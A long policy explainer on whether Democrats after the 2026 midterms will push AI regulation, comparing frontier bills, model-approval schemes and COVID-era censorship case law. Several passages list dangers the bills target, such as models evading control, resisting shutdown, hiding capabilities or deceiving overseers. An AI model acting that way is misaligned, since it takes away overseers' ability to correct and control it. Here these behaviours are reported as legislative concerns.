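| Consumer and child protection | Bracy expects the Senate Commerce Committee to consider children's online safety. Pallone is examining companies that set personalized prices. |
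| Privacy | Bracy expects interest in a federal privacy law from committees in both chambers. |
| Chip exports | Van Hollen wants stronger export controls. Slotkin wants to stop sales of powerful chips to China. |

Frontier safety is the only issue that leads naturally to anything like the department Sacks described, and most frontier safety proposals concern testing or a pause. Abdul El-Sayed, newly elected to the Senate from Michigan, came closer to that idea during his campaign, when he called for an independent agency with the power to police AI developers.

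Data centers have the broadest appeal, and Schumer named them first. A large push could therefore focus on them and leave Sacks's other three claims untested.

### The voters

Most American voters favor new government rules on AI and think Congress and the Trump administration take its risks too lightly, according to Reuters's summary of its October poll. The summary gives no percentages, so it doesn't show how large the majority is.

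Very few people based their vote on AI. In October, a New York Times/Siena poll asked voters to name, in their own words, the issue that mattered most to their vote, and less than 0.5% chose AI or data centers, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The question allowed only one answer, so voters who want AI rules could still have named an issue that mattered more to them, such as the price of groceries.

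Local votes gave a much stronger signal. In *A generative election*, Merchant (2026) counted 41 ballot measures on data centers, and voters took the restrictive side in all but one. Merchant quotes a Semafor report that measures succeeded in more than 30 localities across nine states. Residents of Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into the city charter. Semafor also reported that Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races had run ads against technology companies or data centers.

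Forty out of 41 is a remarkable result, but the places were not a random sample. Measures usually reach the ballot where a project is planned nearby or opponents have organized, so a national vote on the same question would probably have been closer. People can also vote against a noisy data center that uses a lot of water without having any view on whether experts should test frontier models. The votes are good evidence that Democrats will legislate on data centers, but weaker evidence that they will legislate on frontier safety.

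Technology shares fell sharply on November 5, which Reuters attributed to fears that the new Congress would slow AI development and that the industry's enormous spending would not pay off. The fall in prices doesn't show how much each fear mattered. The day before, Goldman Sachs had warned that temporary moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned expansion of American data center capacity. States and towns can impose such moratoria without Congress, so the sell-off is a poor guide to what investors expected from federal law.

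### The super PACs

Politicians also had to consider spending by super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. They spent most of it before November, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

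The money came from two networks. Leading the Future wants light national regulation that overrides state laws. Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Public First described the results as a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, and Hashim wrote that the safety groups had won big.

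That makes the safety groups look a little more effective than they were. Most Republicans whom either network supported lost, roughly as one would expect in a year when Democrats won Senate seats in Kansas and Texas. A primary is a better test, because both candidates belong to the same party and a national swing can't decide the result. In June Alex Bores, a co-author of New York State's AI safety law, ran in the Democratic primary for the state's 12th District. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million to stop him, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the nomination still went to an advocate of regulation.

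Neither side showed that its spending could decide an election, and that alone may change how Congress behaves. A super PAC influences legislators largely by making them fear it will spend against them. Hashim expects members to fear Leading the Future less now, and even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Still, the network ended the cycle with just over $20 million left, and its donors could give again in 2028.

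### Did the election give Democrats a mandate?

Hashim thinks AI did not decide most people's votes, but that the election would determine what happens to AI. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, saw a mandate to rein in the frontier labs and data centers, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). Newton agrees that voters punished Republicans over prices, corruption and the conflict with Iran, but thinks anger at the administration's closeness to big technology companies was another powerful cause. He cites Gina Hinojosa, who unseated the governor of Texas after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centers, and Sherrod Brown, who won an Ohio Senate seat after calling his opponent "the face of data centers".

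Hashim has the better evidence about voters, since two candidates' wins don't show why people voted for them and the Times/Siena figure is very low. But politicians' beliefs about the election matter more for predicting what Congress will do. Some Democrats mentioned AI in their victory speeches. Hickenlooper called the time until the presidential election a "two-year audition" and listed AI safety among three things the party must deliver. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate in 2028, has already set out a plan for AI rules, and a contested primary would give his rivals a reason to produce their own.

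Franzen (2026) writes in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that there is "no single Democratic AI mandate". Democrats took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, in states as different as Maine and Texas, so the new senators answer to very different voters.

### Reasons for doubt

AI will compete with other issues for the new majority's time. Hickenlooper's other two priorities were affordability and accountability, and Franzen expects fights with the administration over investigations, spending and nominees. A confirmation battle or a government shutdown can use up weeks of Senate floor time. This could delay AI bills or keep them from a vote, but it would do little to stop committees from writing them.

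Divisions within the party are a more serious obstacle. In June, Roll Call reported that Democrats were splitting between compromise and sweeping regulation, and a leading House Democrat undercut the bipartisan draft that Trahan had helped write. The range of positions has since widened. Casar and Sanders want to curb the development of superintelligence, while Scott Peters, a moderate from California, told Politico that the discussion so far was "pretty populist, pretty devoid of fact". Democrats on both sides could introduce their own bills and describe that as a push, but a single major bill would need most of them to agree on the text.

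After the 2016 election, many in Congress concluded that social media platforms needed regulation. Mark Zuckerberg testified in 2018 and other executives followed, but as Newton points out, Congress never passed meaningful rules, and judges and juries did most of the regulating. He thinks Democrats could repeat this failure with AI because they have no agreed definition of a "safe" system and no fallback if a bill stalls. The groups fighting data centers, the parents of children harmed by chatbots and the safety super PACs also rarely talk to each other.

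Newton's comparison is a good reason to doubt that a law will follow, but it hardly counts against Sacks's first claim. In the years after 2016 there were many hearings, bills and angry speeches about social media, so a prediction of a major push in Congress would have been right.

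## Do the proposals include a federal AI department that must approve models?

The proposals partly fit that description. When Sacks spoke on November 7, two proposals from the Democratic side called for a new cabinet-level body for AI: Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill to ban superintelligence, and Abdul El-Sayed's campaign plan in Michigan. Within a month, Senator Adam Schiff of California had introduced a bill that would require approval before the release of an advanced model, but it put the regulator inside the existing Commerce Department. Most of the other proposals would let a company release its model unless the government stopped it.

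The main practical difference is that government inaction prevents a model's release under an approval rule but allows it under a power to block. If every model needed approval, a slow or understaffed agency would hold up every company. With only a power to block, the same agency would stop almost no one, even developers it ought to stop.

### How approval would work

No federal law requires approval for AI models today, and the details would depend on the bill, but the process would need roughly these steps:

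1. A threshold, such as an amount of computing used in training, determines which models need approval.
2. The developer submits the model with its own risk assessment, and gives examiners access to records and staff.
3. The examiners test for specified dangers, for instance whether the model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, or whether it resists a shutdown. They could be government employees or private organizations that hold a government license.
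4. The agency compares the results with a safety standard and approves or refuses the release.
5. The agency may attach conditions, such as limiting access to vetted customers or forbidding the developer to publish the model's weights (the numbers that anyone would need in order to run a copy).
6. A developer that disagrees can appeal, usually within the agency first and then to a court.

Other kinds of regulation let the developer decide whether to release a model. Disclosure laws require it to publish its risk assessments but let it decide how to respond to them. An audit often checks only whether a developer followed its own safety plan, so a developer with a lax plan can pass. Liability, which Sacks prefers, relies on the threat of lawsuits after harm occurs.

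### The Obernolte-Trahan draft and the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have produced two texts that are easy to confuse. The first, the Great American AI Act, is a 269-page discussion draft dated June 4. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists four parts, on frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation. The second is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a much shorter bill they introduced on July 23. It turned the draft's part on frontier AI into formal legislative text, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

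The June draft had no approval step. It covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which would have to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks and follow them. Private "independent verification organizations" would audit the developers. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would certify these auditors. CAISI would get $100 million a year for three years and write voluntary standards, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Developers that broke the rules would face fines of up to $1 million a day. Courts could also issue injunctions against them, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

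The July bill goes further. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and it sorts developers into three tiers:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year.
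- A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also hire a licensed verification organization.

Unlike the auditors, the verifiers judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough, as well as whether the developer followed them. They weigh a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk to decide whether the benefits are greater. They can only report and recommend, but a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

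Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on March 1. The developer has until March 11 to request a hearing, and the secretary must rule within 30 days of the request, by April 10 at the latest. The order expires by April 15 unless the secretary has replaced it with a final order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. Until there is a final order, the developer can go to court only to argue that the law itself is unconstitutional, so it could wait six weeks to challenge the order on any other grounds. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

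This is a serious power, but it isn't pre-release approval. At the hearing, the secretary has to show that the evidence supports the order, whereas under an approval rule the developer would normally have to show that its model is safe. The bill also has a requirement that resembles a license, because a large developer can't build or release a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, and nobody examines the model before accepting the statement.

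The emergency power depends on an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as only a foreseeable and material risk of serious harm. Read literally, the secretary could stop a model because a risk exists today, even if the harm might be years away. A court would probably give the word "imminent" some weight, but the definition leaves the secretary more discretion than the phrase suggests.

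The bill lets a new under secretary of commerce for AI security raise the computing threshold but not lower it. Developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less computing, so models as dangerous as today's could eventually fall below the threshold, and only Congress could bring them back under the law.

In one respect, the July bill would narrow the government's power over AI companies. Its procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. On June 12 the Trump administration responded to the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos with export controls, a decision that LawAI, a legal research group, called unprecedented. Under the FRONTIER Act, an administration with that kind of worry would have to make a written finding and defend it.

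Both texts would override state laws. The June draft would have suspended state rules on model development for three years. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called that a "generational mistake" in Roll Call. The July bill overrides fewer laws but has no expiry date. It targets state rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the targeted laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still protect minors and apply their general laws.

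### The bills of December 2026

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. On December 4, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared her new version with Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which is a big change from the summer.

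Only the MONITOR Act matches Sacks's description of approval. It would create a licensing regime that requires developers to get permission before releasing an advanced model. Private verification organizations would do the testing. Trahan's new version also uses private verifiers but has no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three.

They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest proposal, although it isn't a licensing law. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, even for internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable if their models harmed third parties through actions the developers didn't intend. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's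 models improve and require human oversight of AI research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

Most of this would start 18 months after the law passed, though the secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in mid-2027, its testing rules would take effect around the end of 2028, just before a new president took office. The bill that Hashim and colleagues call the toughest would therefore leave the industry under something like the present rules, apart from the secretary's emergency powers, for nearly the whole period Sacks's forecast covers.

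The sponsors had published an outline on November 19, 12 days after the November 7 podcast, in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Sacks may have heard that such bills were coming, but he couldn't have cited them on the podcast.

### The Senate talks

Senators discussed a power to block models in Republican-led negotiations two months before the election. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a September 11 Reuters report on their draft. The senators drafting it were John Thune, then the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, the senior Democrat in the talks.

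Their draft would impose a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. Developers of the most capable models would have to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would override state AI laws.

The senators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Reuters relied on four unnamed sources, and the senators had published no text, so these terms may have changed. The draft isn't among the three serious frontier bills that Hashim and colleagues counted in December.

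### The two plans with a new department

Sanders and Casar propose the federal AI department that Sacks predicted. Barrett (2026) reported on September 23, in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, that their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. Sanders and Casar write in their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that development of advanced AI would stop until the new regulator was running and had written clear rules and "model review processes". The regulator would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

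The summary doesn't say whether each model would need its own approval after the pause, but it probably would, because a review process has to exist before development can resume. The bill goes well beyond what Sacks described. He expected regulators to approve some models and reject others, while Sanders and Casar would first stop advanced development and permanently ban part of it. A company that broke the ban would face forced dissolution (the "corporate death penalty"), and individuals could get up to 20 years in prison.

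The bill sets a surprisingly low bar for superintelligence. Its definition covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" over a wide range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Merely matching people is well short of what the term usually means, and some models already on sale arguably meet the definition. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would therefore have to decide whether part of the existing industry was legal.

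El-Sayed's plan builds on that bill. *AI Under Control* (Avachat, 2026), published on his campaign's website, calls for a "Cabinet-Level, Independent AI Safety Agency" that could inspect labs, block releases, and order a pause or a shutdown. Industry fees would fund the agency, and danger found in testing would trigger action automatically. El-Sayed would freeze the training and release of the most powerful systems until independent scientists certified that it was safe to resume. Developers would have to prove their AI safe, a requirement he compares with the rules for nuclear weapons and new drugs.

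The words "cabinet-level" and "independent" in the agency's name are hard to reconcile, since the president can normally fire cabinet members at will. El-Sayed tries to address this by having people outside the agency choose a scientific board to manage its governance, and by barring its officials from later profiting from the companies they regulated.

### Amodei's proposals

Amodei's ideas overlap with the Democrats' bills. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June he called for mandatory tests and said the government should be able to block dangerous systems. Anthropic's framework from that month, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would have each frontier developer engage at least one outside evaluator to publish a review of its risk reports.

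In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls for mandatory risk assessments, evaluators inside the labs, and government power to block risky training. He also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build its successor. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, calls this a speed limit and notes that Anthropic already runs a 14-day version internally. The wait is an odd fit for Sacks's prediction because it restricts how a lab uses its own model, not what the public may use. Parekh describes the package as "a federal floor, not a ceiling", which would leave states free to go further.

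### The proposals side by side

A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

| Proposal | Who is covered | Who tests or monitors | Power over release | Penalties | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft (June) | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Certified private auditors check compliance | No approval; courts can issue injunctions | Up to $1 million a day | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
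| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (July) | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, in three tiers | Licensed private verifiers assess the largest developers' precautions | Commerce secretary can suspend a model | $1 million a day; $10 million a day and prison for defying an order | Overrides laws on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| Senate draft (September) | Developers of the most capable models | Senators disagreed | Government can block a release | — | Overrides them |
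| Sanders-Casar bill (September) | Developers of advanced AI | New department monitors for dangerous capabilities | Pause until a review process exists; permanent ban on superintelligence | Dissolution; up to 20 years in prison | Summary doesn't mention them |
| El-Sayed plan (October) | Developers of the most powerful systems | New agency inspects labs | Agency can block, pause or shut down | — | — |
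| Amodei's proposals (November) | Frontier developers | Outside testers and resident evaluators | Government can block | — | States can go further |
| MONITOR Act (December) | Developers of advanced models | Private verifiers | Approval required | — | Keeps stronger ones |
| SAFE AI Act draft (December) | Frontier developers | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce secretary can block | Liability for harm to third parties | Keeps stronger ones |
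| FRONTIER Act, revised (December) | Frontier developers | Private verifiers | Government can block | — | Keeps stronger ones |

### Which proposals come closest, and who supports them

The Sanders-Casar bill and El-Sayed's plan come closest to Sacks's road map as a whole, and the MONITOR Act comes closest on model approval. Sacks was therefore describing something that some politicians want. But if he meant to describe the Democratic Party's plan, he was wrong to include a federal AI department, which is an idea from the party's left wing.

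None of the three proposals has shown broad support. When Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that its level of support was unclear. El-Sayed will have only one vote in the Senate. Hashim and colleagues name only Schiff as a sponsor of the MONITOR Act. But Schiff is a fairly mainstream Democrat, so his licensing bill makes Sacks's forecast about federal approval of AI models more plausible than it looked in November.

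The bills without a licensing step have slightly wider support. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as sponsors of the July version, which the House sent to two committees the day it was introduced. Obernolte hasn't formally joined Trahan's revision, though the two are still discussing it. That makes the SAFE AI Act, with Maloy, the only bipartisan bill of the three now under discussion. In June, the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the Obernolte-Trahan draft within hours, even though it was bipartisan. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's latest proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic.

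Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, could matter more than any of these sponsors because most frontier AI bills would go through her committee. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) describes six principles for legislation and executive action that she set out in October.

Some Republicans also support strong powers over AI models, including Thune, Cruz, Obernolte, Maloy and Josh Hawley of Missouri. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) describes Hawley's bill to make the Energy Department test the most powerful models, with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that refuse. Hawley introduced it more than a year before Sacks's prediction.

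In July 2026 Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The advocacy site 5 Calls says the bill also requires tests before deployment.

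Even the Trump administration has considered licensing. LawAI reports that senior officials talked about a mandatory regime like the Food and Drug Administration's. *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, a July article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office reposted, referred to restrictions that the White House had "abruptly imposed" on new models. Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. That seems a little strong, because the current scheme is officially voluntary, but it is fair to say that Democrats are not the only ones who would hold back a model.

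### What dangers the proposals name

The bills mostly target physical and technical disasters. The FRONTIER Act covers harm to more than 50 people in a single incident, or more than $1 billion in property damage, if a model contributes in one of three ways. The model could help someone make "a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, or cyber weapon". It could act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it could contribute by "evading control" of its developer or user. The bill excludes information that the public can already get elsewhere in much the same form.

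Cruz said the Senate talks dealt with catastrophic biological or nuclear threats. Amodei's June list consisted of cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under the Kill Switch Act, a model could be shut down if it hid its capabilities, evaded shutdown orders, or behaved in a way that led to at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.

Sanders and Casar's proposal covers AI that could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". Their summary also mentions AI capable of "subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorized cyberattacks". In the September announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, they also warned that AI could help people develop biological weapons.

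El-Sayed names the dangers of "AI resisting shutdown, deceiving human overseers, or helping build weapons of mass destruction". His plan also has the widest social aims, since it incorporates his June platform, which would give the public half the equity in frontier companies and forbid the use of AI to deny medical care or conduct warrantless surveillance. Cantwell's framework addresses "catastrophic risks and other AI harms", and "other" could cover a great deal. The FRONTIER Act and the Sanders-Casar summary don't list misinformation or dissent, the subjects of Sacks's imagined "notes", among the dangers, but that doesn't settle whether officials could stretch the listed dangers to cover speech.

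### Would approval make AI safer?

The best argument for approval is that some mistakes can't be undone, so only a check before release comes in time. If a developer publishes the weights of a model that can help people make a biological weapon, a later order to withdraw it achieves almost nothing. Lawsuits don't work well either, because a pandemic could do far more damage than any company could pay for, and beyond that point the prospect of being sued no longer makes a developer more careful.

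Requiring approval also takes the release decision away from people who have strong reasons to say yes. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that the companies racing to ship products also decide whether those products are safe, and that few outside experts can check them because nearly 70% of new AI PhDs now go straight into the private sector. A power to block releases helps less, because the government has to notice the danger and assemble its evidence, perhaps in days, while the developer knows the model much better and can release it in the meantime.

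But nobody yet knows how to test a model well enough to certify it as safe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says the audits and severe-risk evaluations in a blueprint from OpenAI rely on methods "that do not yet exist" and will take years to build. Even an originator of the independent verification model admits "We are flying blind" in *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article supporting the Obernolte-Trahan draft.

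Weak tests are a problem for any rule, but they are a bigger problem for one that requires approval. An examiner needs only one convincing demonstration of danger to block a model, but has to conclude that no serious danger remains to approve it, which is much harder to establish. Customers may then treat the approval as a guarantee. An agency aware of this could refuse nearly every model, or it could approve nearly every model and make the process a formality.

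Approval before release also comes too late for some accidents. In the Hugging Face incident, which Sanders and El-Sayed both cite, OpenAI wasn't releasing anything, so a rule about release would not have applied. The SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act cover internal use for this reason, but even under a rule that requires tests before internal use, a model could still escape during the tests.

These arguments support requiring approval most strongly for an open model that has shown signs of a dangerous ability, and least for a small update to a model that runs only on the developer's servers, because the developer can switch it off the same day. None of the bills and plans in the table is known to make approval depend on whether the developer could withdraw the model.

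## Could model approval become a means of censorship?

It could, because an agency that can keep a product off the market can also ask its maker for changes that the law doesn't require. How likely that is depends on how narrowly the law defines the dangers that officials may consider and on whether courts treat a model's answers as speech, neither of which is covered in Sacks's forecast.

Sacks's argument starts from the pressure officials put on social media companies during COVID. Officials then could only complain and threaten, while a regulator that approves models could cost a developer a lot of money just by delaying a decision. People will also get much of what they read through AI models, so changing one model's answers could affect more people than removing any single post.

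Sacks is right that the power to approve models would give officials leverage over developers, and the Supreme Court has said much the same about regulators in general. He has less support for expecting officials to abuse that power, since they may not want to censor and developers can sue if they try.

Developers already decide how their models handle disputed questions, so models wouldn't be neutral even without official influence. The video description that Sundance reproduced lists "the values written into AI models" among Sacks's concerns. But people who dislike one company's answers can switch to another model, whereas a regulator could press every developer for the same change.

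### What officials asked of the platforms

The best record of the COVID-era pressure comes from a lawsuit that Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users brought against dozens of federal officials in 2022. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out many of the relevant emails in *Missouri v. Biden* (2023).

White House officials wanted more than the removal of particular posts. One asked Facebook at least twelve times about its internal policies, including how much content it was demoting (showing to fewer people). An official wrote that the White House probably didn't want Facebook to remove "vaccine hesitant stuff", but that "slowing it down seems reasonable". This request is the closest match to Sacks's imagined "notes", because it concerned lawful opinion and sought a change that the posts' writers might never notice.

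The pressure peaked in July 2021. President Biden said the platforms were "killing people" by failing to act on misinformation, and a few days later a White House official said the administration was reviewing their legal liability. Facebook asked how it could "get back to a good place" with the White House. It then began removing posts by the "disinfo dozen", a group of influencers whom officials had singled out, although it had earlier said the group wasn't breaking its rules.

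Other agencies were milder. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) flagged posts and told companies which claims about the virus it considered false, but the companies often asked for those fact checks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) forwarded reports of false election information, typically with a note that it would not reward or punish companies for their response.

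### What the courts decided

On July 4, 2023, federal district judge Terry Doughty ruled that officials at the White House and four agencies had probably violated the First Amendment. He found that they had likely coerced social media platforms, or "significantly encouraged" them, so strongly that the platforms' decisions counted as the government's own. His order barred officials from even urging companies to take down protected speech.

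In *State of Missouri v. Biden* (2023), the Fifth Circuit agreed with much of the reasoning behind the order but narrowed it to coercion and significant encouragement. It concluded that the White House, the Surgeon General's office and the FBI had likely done both, and that the CDC had likely encouraged the platforms without coercing them. After a rehearing that October, the judges reached the same conclusion about CISA as about the CDC. These findings were preliminary, about what the plaintiffs would probably be able to prove at trial.

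In *Murthy v. Missouri*, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the ruling by six votes to three in June 2024, without deciding whether the officials had broken the law. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that none of the plaintiffs had standing, the personal stake needed to sue. Because they wanted an order against future pressure, they had to show a substantial risk that an official would soon cause a platform to suppress their own speech. Their evidence from the past had to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform restricted a particular plaintiff.

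In Murthy v. Missouri, the plaintiffs mostly couldn't show that federal officials had caused platforms to restrict their posts. Facebook had announced broader rules on COVID misinformation in early February 2021, before White House officials began contacting the company. Jill Hines, a healthcare activist, had the strongest case among them, but Facebook had started restricting her before nearly all of its contacts with the officials. By the time she sued, those contacts had become much less frequent.

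Barrett also criticized the evidence. The Fifth Circuit had described the platforms' response to the July 2021 criticism as "total compliance", but she noted that on several occasions platforms told the White House that a flagged post didn't violate their rules. She wrote that many of Doughty's findings appeared to be "clearly erroneous". For example, he had cited a "streamlined process for censorship requests" at Twitter, but the underlying emails concerned a portal that Twitter mentioned after an official asked it to remove an account impersonating Biden's granddaughter.

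Sacks can fairly say that officials pressed the companies hard. The Supreme Court majority accepted that the government had "played a role in at least some" moderation decisions. But it did not decide whether the pressure was unlawful or take a position on the legal test the Fifth Circuit had used. Three dissenting justices thought the conduct "blatantly unconstitutional", according to *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!* from the Louisiana Attorney General's Office.

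The standing rule could matter more for AI than it did for social media. People usually find out when Facebook removes their posts, but if a developer softened an AI's answer at an official's request, no user would lose a post and most would never know. Users could argue that they had a right to receive the original answer, but Barrett called a similar "right to listen" theory "startlingly broad" and required a specific connection between listener and speaker. The developer could sue, but the defendant would be the office that decides whether it can sell its next model.

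### Zuckerberg's letter and the settlements

Two months after the Supreme Court's decision, Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Facebook's parent company Meta, gave Sacks's side some useful evidence. He wrote to the House Judiciary Committee that senior Biden officials had "repeatedly pressured" Facebook for months to take down COVID content, including humor and satire. He called the pressure wrong and regretted that the company had not been more outspoken, according to AP's *Zuckerberg says the White House pressured Facebook to 'censor' some COVID-19 content* (2024). The White House replied that it had encouraged responsible action but left companies to make their own choices.

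Zuckerberg had reasons to please the letter's recipient, a Republican chairman and Trump ally, so his regret is weaker evidence than the emails. He also wrote that officials "expressed a lot of frustration" when the company disagreed. Facebook could therefore sometimes refuse, but a company awaiting approval for its next product might not dare to.

The lawsuit ended in March 2026 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. It bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA from threatening social media companies with punishment unless they suppress protected speech. It also bars them from unilaterally directing or vetoing the companies' moderation decisions. Foundation for Freedom Online's *Free Speech Win* says these restrictions last ten years, but the Free Speech Center's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* describes them as permanent. Officials may still criticize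 posts and give companies information.

The decree is of little use to an AI developer. It covers only five named platforms and leaves out the White House, which sent the sharpest messages. It also exempts action that a statute or regulation authorizes, and an official enforcing a future AI law would invoke that exemption. The *Washington Post* editorial board still thought later litigants could use the decree as an example against the government.

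In May 2026 the government also settled a suit by Alex Berenson, a writer and critic of the COVID vaccines whose account Twitter had suspended. An official quoted by the Justice Department (2026) said the settlement "proves such injustices are over". The settlement proves little, because the Trump administration was defending conduct it had already denounced in an executive order. Neither agreement came after a trial, so the main question from *Murthy* is still undecided.

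### When a request becomes a threat

The law on official pressure is clearer than the COVID litigation might suggest. Officials may try to persuade a company, even rudely, but may not threaten it with government action in order to suppress speech. The leading older case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent a distributor letters listing books it considered objectionable and said that it would not need to recommend prosecution if the distributor cooperated, and police officers followed up. The commission had no power to punish anyone, but the Supreme Court treated its letters as censorship.

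The closest case to model approval is about insurance. Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which could fine insurers or take away their licenses, according to *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group. The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that in 2018 Vullo met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's and offered to overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Vullo denies it.

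All nine U.S. Supreme Court justices sided with the NRA at that stage of *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). The test in the case is whether an official's conduct, viewed in context, could reasonably convey a threat of adverse action meant to punish or suppress speech. An offer of leniency can count as well as an open threat. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the greater and more direct an official's authority, the less free a person will feel to ignore a directive, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court rules for NRA in First Amendment suit*.

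This supports Sacks's point about leverage, but it also gives the developer a better case in court. Senator Elizabeth Warren once wrote to Amazon about a COVID book she considered misleading and asked it to change the algorithms that promoted such products. Another appeals court found no coercion, partly because a single senator can't penalize Amazon. The head of a model-approval agency could hardly make that defense, because he or she would control the developer's license.

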